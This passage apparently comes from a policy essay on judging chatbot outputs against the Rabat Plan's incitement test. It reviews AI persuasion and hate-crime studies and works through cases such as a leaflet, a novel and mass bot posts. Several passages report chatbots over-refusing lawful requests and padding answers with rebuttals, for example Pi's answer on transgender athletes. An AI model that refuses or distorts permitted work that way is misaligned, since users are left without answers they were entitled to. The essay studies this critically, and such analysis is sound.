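That result is worrying for hateful text because a model can produce false accusations about a group as quickly as true statements. But the models seem to have gained their advantage by supplying a lot of material in a live exchange. A leaflet has room for only a few claims and can't answer a reader's objections. The findings are therefore probably more relevant to a chatbot that argues with its user than to one that writes a leaflet for the user to print.

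The fourth experiment measured an action, donating to charity. Participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children after talking to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 or to a canvasser from a UK fundraising firm. Compared with the control group, the model increased the average donation by 21.3 pence and the canvassers increased it by 6.6 pence. This shows that a model can influence behaviour as well as opinions. But giving a few pence to a children's charity is legal and admirable, whereas someone who attacks a neighbour risks prison and has to overcome moral objections. Hackenburg and colleagues also note earlier findings that AI's effects on attitudes and on behaviour can be uncorrelated.

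In September 2026 the researchers contacted the participants again. Among those who answered, the models' effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points just after the conversation to 1.9 points five to ten months later. After about four and a half months, the researchers could no longer detect an effect on a new donation decision. If hateful persuasion fades in a similar way, most of the danger from a single conversation would come soon after it, which is a practical reason to care about imminence. The experiments did not test whether repeated conversations sustain or compound the effect, so the decay is little reassurance about a companion chatbot that repeats the same accusation every evening.

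The participants were paid volunteers talking to strangers, and Hackenburg and colleagues caution that people who would avoid such conversations may respond differently. An earlier, much larger study, described in AISI's *How do AI models persuade?*, included over 76,000 participants, 19 models and more than 700 political issues. It also examined political attitudes rather than violence.

### Hateful posts and offline attacks

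Studies of social media come closer to the harms in Article 20(2). Two of the most prominent are by Müller and Schwarz, who first studied anti-refugee posts on Facebook and attacks on refugees in Germany. As *Race, Ethnicity and National Origin-based Discrimination in Social Media and Hate Crimes* (2019) explains, they compared municipalities in the same week that were otherwise similar but had different levels of social media use. More anti-refugee sentiment on Facebook predicted more violent crimes against refugees where social media use was higher. This design helps to rule out national news as the whole explanation, since news of a terrorist attack, for example, reaches every town in the same week. It doesn't rule it out entirely, because people in towns with heavy social media use might react more strongly to the same news.

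Their second study was about anti-Muslim content in the United States and Donald Trump's use of Twitter. *A Survey of Online Hate Speech through the Causal Lens* (2021) reports that the study associated higher exposure to social media with a 38% larger increase in hate crimes between 2010 and 2017, and concludes from the two studies that online hate speech has a causal effect on hate crimes. Sottiaux describes the wider research more cautiously, as suggesting a correlation and "possibly a causal link". Sottiaux's description seems fairer, because hate crimes probably have many causes and researchers can only control for the ones they can measure.

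Violence also affects what people write. *The Effect of Extremist Violence on Hateful Speech Online* (2018) used more than 150 million Twitter and Reddit messages, collected over 19 months, to estimate how online hate speech would have developed without particular extremist attacks. Messages directly advocating violence tended to increase after the attacks. Some of the correlation between posts and crimes could therefore arise because crimes prompt posts, or because each leads to more of the other. A provider should likewise expect more requests for hateful text just after an attack, when the text may be most dangerous.

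Even if these studies firmly established a causal effect, they would not prove a case against one speaker. Müller and Schwarz compared places with more and less exposure to a large body of content, so their results can't show which post led to which attack. The results are more useful to a platform or provider deciding how to treat a large volume of similar text.

None of the studies described here measured incitement by text that a model had written. Hackenburg and colleagues tested models' effects on policy attitudes and donations, while the social media studies examined hate crimes without identifying whether a model had written any of the posts. The two sets of results can't be combined to estimate the risk of incitement, because a shift of 14 points on a policy scale can't be converted into a number of attacks. The one-in-1,000 figure in the example therefore remains a guess. A provider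 can still rank requests by danger, since a leaflet naming a street where a mob gathered yesterday is more dangerous than a villain's monologue on any plausible estimate.

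## Combining the six factors in worked cases

Paragraph 29 of the Rabat Plan proposes the six factors but gives no rule for combining them, so a court or a provider has to choose a rule. That choice can reverse the result, especially when a model wrote the text and nobody's intent is obvious. For example, a low likelihood of harm settles a case only if a text has to satisfy every factor.

### All six factors or a balance

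Two later UN documents, the Faith4Rights one-pager and the guidance for UN field staff, apply the strictest rule, under which speech is a crime only if all six factors are met. This cumulative reading protects speakers well, because a defendant who defeats any one factor must be acquitted.

The Plan's wording supports it less clearly. In OHCHR's published text, only intent and likelihood read like requirements. Negligence and recklessness "are not sufficient", and courts "will have to determine" that there was a reasonable probability of action. By contrast, a court should consider the speaker's position, and its analysis of content or extent "may include" various elements. It is also hard to see how anyone could "fulfil" a context. A more natural reading is that intent and likelihood are conditions, while the other factors are mostly evidence for them. A court would then have to acquit a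 speaker who had no intent to incite, but would not have to acquit a speaker just for being obscure.

On a third reading, a court weighs the factors, so strong ones can make up for weak ones. Paragraph 29 also gives this reading some support, because it lists possible signs of severity, such as cruelty and frequency, without making any of them compulsory. Suppose the local news site that publishes a model's summaries of police reports runs one the day after a riot that blames a whole minority community for a crime. With invented scores from 0 to 1, the text might get 0.9 for context, 0.6 for speaker, 0 for intent, 0.8 for content, 0.7 for extent and 0.6 for likelihood. The average is 0.6, so the text would count as incitement if the threshold were 0.5. On the cumulative reading it would not, because it scores zero for intent.

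If only the model's own intent counted, and a model can't have any, no output could ever qualify as incitement, however violent or widely read it was. The cumulative reading therefore works for chatbots only if it counts a person's intent, such as that of a user who wants a leaflet or a deployer who wrote a hostile system prompt. In the news site case, nobody had such intent if the site's instructions were merely careless. It would be wrong to convict the owner of advocating hatred that nobody meant to promote, but this doesn't help the owner or the provider decide whether the text should go online.

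Weighing also has a technical weakness, because adding up the scores can count one event several times. A riot, for example, makes the context worse, raises the likelihood of harm and suggests that the speaker knew how readers would react, so it is counted three times.

Under the cumulative reading, by contrast, a reviewer who is fairly sure that a text meets each factor should be less sure that it meets all six. If the reviewer is 80% sure of each factor and the factors are independent, the probability that the text meets all six is 0.8<sup>6</sup>, or about 26%. The real figure is probably higher because the factors overlap, but it can't exceed 80%.

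In a 2019 paper, FORUM-ASIA, a network of Asian human rights groups, called on OHCHR to hold a new consultation and update the Plan, given its influence and shortfalls. A clear rule on how the factors combine would be a useful result.

### Five requests under four rules

The readings above suggest three decision rules, and the simplest filters follow a fourth:

- Under the strict rule, a text must meet all six factors, and only a person's actual intent counts.
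- Under the substitute rule, a text must meet all six factors, but the purpose that is evident from the request counts as intent.
- Under the weighing rule, strong factors can make up for weak ones.
- Under the content rule, only the words of the output matter.

The table shows whether five outputs would count as incitement under each rule. It assumes that users do with the text what their requests suggest. Otherwise, each output would have only one reader, and hardly any could meet the extent factor.

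| Request | Main unknown | Strict rule | Substitute rule | Weighing rule | Content rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The arguments people give for restricting immigration | Where the list will appear | No | No | No | No |
| An analysis of genocidal radio propaganda | Whether the user will cut out the quotations | No | No | No | No for the whole text, yes for some quotations |
| A bigoted character's speech in a novel | Whether there is a novel | No, unless the novel is a pretext | No, if the novel seems genuine | Probably not | Yes, if the speech calls for action |
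| A leaflet urging a town to drive out a religious minority before a procession | Who will sign it, and whether readers would act | Only if the user means it and readers are likely to act | Only if readers are likely to act | Yes | Yes |
| 500 variants of a hostile message for automated accounts | What the accounts are for | Probably not | Probably not | Possibly | No for each variant |

The list of arguments would cover subjects such as wages, housing and border control, and attribute the claims to the people who make them. It doesn't matter much where the list appears, because even at a rally it would not call for action against anyone. In the eight-model test described earlier, The Future of Free Speech (2025) found that six models answered all 24 requests for arguments on disputed subjects. The other two, both from Chinese companies, refused some, all on topics sensitive in China. The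 models accepted between 40% and 100% of requests for Facebook posts. But a post in favour of issuing fewer visas would pass all four rules as easily as the list, since reaching an audience doesn't make the argument hateful. A provider may have other reasons to refuse the post, but it can't base the refusal on the Rabat test.

The propaganda request could concern RTLM, a Rwandan radio station that broadcast hostile material about the Tutsi before and during the 1994 genocide. In *Dangerous Speech: A Practical Guide*, the Dangerous Speech Project recounts that an international tribunal convicted two of the station's executives and a newspaper editor, although much of the trial was about ambiguous language that did not explicitly encourage killing. A good analysis therefore has to quote that language and explain what listeners understood by it. A filter that checks each sentence separately,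 rather than the whole output, may miss the explanation and find only propaganda. The user could cut out the quotations and spread them, but would gain little from the model, because the broadcasts already exist. Rewriting a broadcast to target a present-day minority would be a different request.

In the novel, a character tells his neighbours to expel a minority they have lived beside for years. Under the content rule, this counts as incitement if the surrounding scene has little detail. A real novelist passes under both the strict and substitute rules, but the two differ if the user is lying and plans to post the speech as his own. Under the strict rule, his actual intent would count against him, though the model has no way to discover it. Under the substitute rule, he can pass by telling a believable story. The strict rule is therefore better for judging the case afterwards, but only the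 substitute rule can be used during the conversation.

The leaflet would name the town and the minority, tell residents to force their neighbours out, and set the procession as the deadline. The request supplies the time and place that a model usually lacks, and the user's purpose is hardly in doubt. The two cumulative rules still leave the case open, because nobody in the conversation knows whether the residents would act. If the leaflet is anonymous, there is also no speaker whose standing a court could assess, and a literal cumulative reading would perversely clear the author for that reason alone. The Dangerous Speech Project's guide mentions printed flyers as messages that can be dangerous when nobody knows the speaker. Adding a substitute for intent doesn't help, because intent was never the doubtful factor. A provider would be foolish to wait for proof that the residents would act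 before refusing.

For the automated accounts, suppose the message expresses contempt for an ethnic group but does not ask readers to do anything. The model would have to write 500 versions that seem to come from 500 people. Each post falls short on content and is unlikely to make anyone act, so three of the rules would allow it. Under the weighing rule, the number and frequency of posts could outweigh the milder wording. But if the accounts belong to a platform testing whether it can detect coordinated abuse, the purpose would weigh in favor of allowing the posts. If the message did call for expulsion, the content rule would apply to every version, but it would treat 500 posts the same as one.

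Under the content rule, a provider would thus refuse the novelist and allow the campaign. Weighing the factors gives better results on these five requests, but it could also lead a provider to refuse a text that contains no hatred. If a famous politician asked for the immigration arguments during a week of riots, to read out on national television, the other factors could outweigh the harmless content. A provider could avoid this by first checking whether the text, or the whole set of texts, expresses hatred of people in a protected group or calls for action against them, and weighing the other factors only if it does. This is a rule for deciding what a model should write, and a refusal under it is not a finding that anyone has committed incitement.

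### Three classes and three responses

Courts also have more options than convicting or acquitting. Paragraph 20 of the Plan distinguishes expression that is a crime, expression that may justify a civil suit or administrative sanctions, and expression that carries no sanction but raises concern about tolerance, civility and respect for the rights of others. In her introduction to the same report, the High Commissioner describes the third category using respect for the "convictions" of others instead of their rights. The Plan's wording is better for a provider, because a joke about a doctrine can disregard someone's convictions without affecting their rights.

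A chatbot can refuse a request, answer it with changes, or answer it as asked. One could match these options to the Rabat Plan's three classes of expression, so that the model refuses to write criminal text, changes text that might justify a civil or administrative sanction, and writes the rest as asked.

The top of this scheme needs correcting because the law classifies what a person does with a text. The user may commit an offence by putting the procession leaflet through letterboxes, but a lawyer who needs it translated for an asylum hearing does not. A provider should therefore respond according to the likely use of the text, judging from the request, by translating the leaflet for the lawyer and refusing the user who wants to distribute it.

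For the Plan's middle category, civil remedies include a right of correction and a right of reply as well as damages. A model can do something similar by correcting a false claim about a group or adding the group's answer to it. It can also replace a real minority with an invented one, or summarise a dispute instead of writing one side's slogans. OpenAI and Anthropic both try to use this middle ground between refusing and fully complying. The Future of Free Speech describes OpenAI's "safe completions" as a way to reduce outright refusals, and Anthropic tries to give high-level information in response to ambiguous requests.

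Changes can go too far, however. In their 2024 tests, Calvet-Bademunt and Mchangama asked Inflection's chatbot Pi why some people oppose transgender women's participation in professional women's tournaments. Pi used 55 words to give the reasons and 92 to say why they were wrong. The researchers still counted this as an answer. A right of reply normally leaves the original statement intact, and a model does more than reply when it uses most of its answer to dispute the view it was asked to explain. Changes are easier to justify when they remove a specific danger, such as the name of a real street, than when they express disapproval.

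Most of the five requests then have a fairly clear response. The model should write the immigration arguments and the propaganda analysis as asked. It should also write the novelist's speech, though it could suggest an invented town if the user has named a real one where tension is high. It should refuse the leaflet and could offer a neutral account of the dispute over the procession. For the 500 posts, it should ask what they are for and refuse if they are for a campaign.

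If the user says the posts are for testing detection software, the provider may want more than the user's word. Calvet-Bademunt and Mchangama suggest that more permissive access may be appropriate for some users or purposes, such as investigations. A provider could approve a research team once and let it generate the posts as a labelled dataset, so that the team would not have to justify itself in every conversation.

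### Whether a provider may refuse lawful text

The 500 posts may be legal, so a model that refuses to write them may be refusing lawful text. The Future of Free Speech is wary of such refusals, and its 2025 review examined whether companies' rules prohibit speech in the Plan's lowest class. The organisation is particularly worried about overbroad bans that block lawful speech a user has explicitly requested. In its view, people increasingly use these systems to learn and argue, so a model that refuses lawful topics or favours certain views narrows public debate as well as the user's own conversation.

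Calvet-Bademunt and Mchangama had already argued that the position of the large providers makes this worse, because users have few alternatives if the main companies all restrict the same speech. Chatbots also refused to write Facebook posts expressing views that many people hold. In a 2023 Gallup poll that the researchers cite, 69% of Americans thought that transgender athletes should play only on teams that match their birth gender. The researchers believe that refusing to express such views can exclude part of society and reduce empathy for the people who hold them. They also warn that vague rules leave a company exposed to informal government pressure, because it can't point to a clear policy when an official asks it to suppress something.

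The Future of Free Speech accepts strict controls on chatbots with a narrow purpose, such as customer service, but objects to broad refusals by general-purpose models.

The best reply is that the Rabat experts proposed the six factors only for crimes. Under the Plan, states may also restrict hate speech below the level of incitement to protect the rights of others or public order. The Plan describes self-regulation, where effective, as the preferable way to handle professional issues in the media. None of this obliges a company to write everything that falls short of a crime. The argument from market power has also become less convincing, since seven of the eight models in the 2025 test answered at least 73% of the controversial prompts. A user refused by one provider could usually have tried another, though that could change if providers' rules converged. The test covered lawful political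 controversies, so it doesn't show how easily users could find a model that writes abuse.

The case for refusing starts with the people the text is about. The Dangerous Speech Project describes the most familiar harm of hate speech as direct damage to the feelings, self-respect or dignity of those who encounter it. This harm doesn't depend on inciting anyone else. Amnesty International's report on Facebook included speech that may fall below the Article 20(2) threshold because such speech affects the right to equality and non-discrimination. According to the project's guide, the philosopher Jeremy Waldron goes further and argues that hate speech does intolerable damage to entire societies, even in fairly peaceful times. Susan Benesch explains in *Dangerous speech* that hateful speech affects people gradually and through repetition, so judging one statement at a time can miss the harm.

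Sottiaux raises a similar concern about the law. He proposes that the European Court of Human Rights apply uniform incitement criteria, but this would leave some severe vilification without a remedy, so he also wants a second track of protection. For a provider, the equality argument means that a model shouldn't produce unlimited contemptuous text about a minority just because each piece is lawful. Members of the minority would have to work and go to school with people who had read it, and some would read it themselves.

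But direct harm requires exposure, so a text that a user reads alone and deletes can't hurt anyone else's dignity. The cumulative harm that Benesch describes also depends on circulation. The equality argument is therefore much stronger for posts that a user plans to publish than for text that stays in a private chat.

Dignity is also harder to define than violence, and vague rules can hurt the people they are meant to protect. The Dangerous Speech Project's guide names Hungary, India, Rwanda, Kazakhstan and Bahrain among the countries where authorities have misused laws against hateful speech to punish journalists, dissenters or minorities. A provider can't punish anyone in that way, but a broad rule could stop a Roma activist from getting help with a bitter satire about the majority or a list of the insults her children hear at school. The guide adds that silencing people may make them more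 likely to turn to violence if they have no peaceful way to express their grievances. This is a serious objection to a state ban, but one chatbot's refusal rarely leaves anyone without a way to speak.

On balance, providers may refuse text that falls below the criminal threshold, but they should have less freedom to do so as the text becomes less dangerous to publish and less contemptuous. A provider can reasonably refuse to mass-produce abuse of an ethnic group even if every post is lawful. Refusing to argue for a disputed policy is not reasonable, because the equality argument concerns attacks on people and gives no right to be free of disagreement. David Kaye, quoted by Calvet-Bademunt and Mchangama, advised companies whose rules differ from international standards to explain the difference in advance. The two researchers found no such explanation in the six policies they read. An explanation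 would at least let users see whether a provider was refusing abuse or avoiding controversy.

### Dangerous speech without intent

The Dangerous Speech framework avoids the problem of a model's intent. It counts any form of expression as dangerous speech if it can make an audience more likely to attack people from another group, or to approve when others do. Approval matters because even in mass violence only a small part of the population attacks anyone, while many others condone the attacks. An analyst considers how much the message, audience, context, speaker and medium each add to the danger, then judges whether the message would make people readier to accept or commit violence.

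| | Rabat threshold test | Dangerous Speech framework |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | Discrimination, hostility or violence | Physical violence |
| Target | National, racial or religious groups | Any group whose defining trait matters to the audience, even an occupation |
| Intent | Necessary | Unnecessary |
| Elements needed in every case | All six, on the cumulative reading | Inflammatory content and a susceptible audience |
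| Result | A crime or not | A place on a scale of danger |
| Purpose | Keeping criminal law for the gravest speech | Early warning and prevention of violence |

The US Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Defusing Hate* (2016) illustrates why intent may be irrelevant to danger. A false rumour that a rival group is planning an attack can make violence against that group seem like self-defence, even if the person who spreads the rumour wants no violence. The Dangerous Speech Project observes that many people pass on frightening messages because they are honestly afraid. These people lack the intent that the Rabat test requires, but the group they fear may be in just as much danger. The danger could also be as great if a local news site's software had made up the rumour and no person had meant anything by it.

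The framework also handles the anonymous leaflet better than a literal cumulative test does. The leaflet's content is inflammatory, so the main remaining question is whether the town's residents are susceptible. The propaganda analysis contains similar language but normally reaches students and historians, so it ranks low. The 500 posts would rank in between, and their number would matter because the project holds that repeated messages can make more extreme ones acceptable. A witness at the Rwandan trial compared RTLM's broadcasts to petrol spread through the country little by little.

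To help analysts judge a message, the project lists five recurring patterns, which it calls hallmarks: dehumanisation, claims that the other group is planning an attack, alleged threats to the audience's unity or purity, alleged attacks on its women and girls, and accusations of disloyalty against its moderate members. Every example of dangerous speech that the project has found contains at least one of these. But because the research began with rhetoric that came before major violence, it can't show how often the same patterns appear where no violence follows. The project cautions that a hallmark does not make a message dangerous. A filter that looked only for hallmarks would repeat the faults of the content rule and flag both the novel and the leaflet.

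A provider that replaced the Rabat test with this framework would miss some incitement to discrimination. Article 20(2) covers such incitement, but the project leaves discrimination out of its definition because physical violence is easier to measure and agree on. The leaflet in which the council candidate asks shopkeepers not to serve a minority would count under the framework only if it also made violence more likely. Assessing the audience would also be difficult, because the project wants analysts with extensive knowledge of the local language, culture and social conditions, and a chatbot often has no information about which town its text is for.

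The project also opposes censorship and making dangerous speech a crime. It prefers to teach people to be less receptive to it. A company would go against the framework's purpose by using it as an automatic reason to refuse requests, but could use it to decide which kinds of requests its staff should study first. The company could also train its model to counter dangerous speech, for example by explaining to a worried resident why a rumour about the procession is false.
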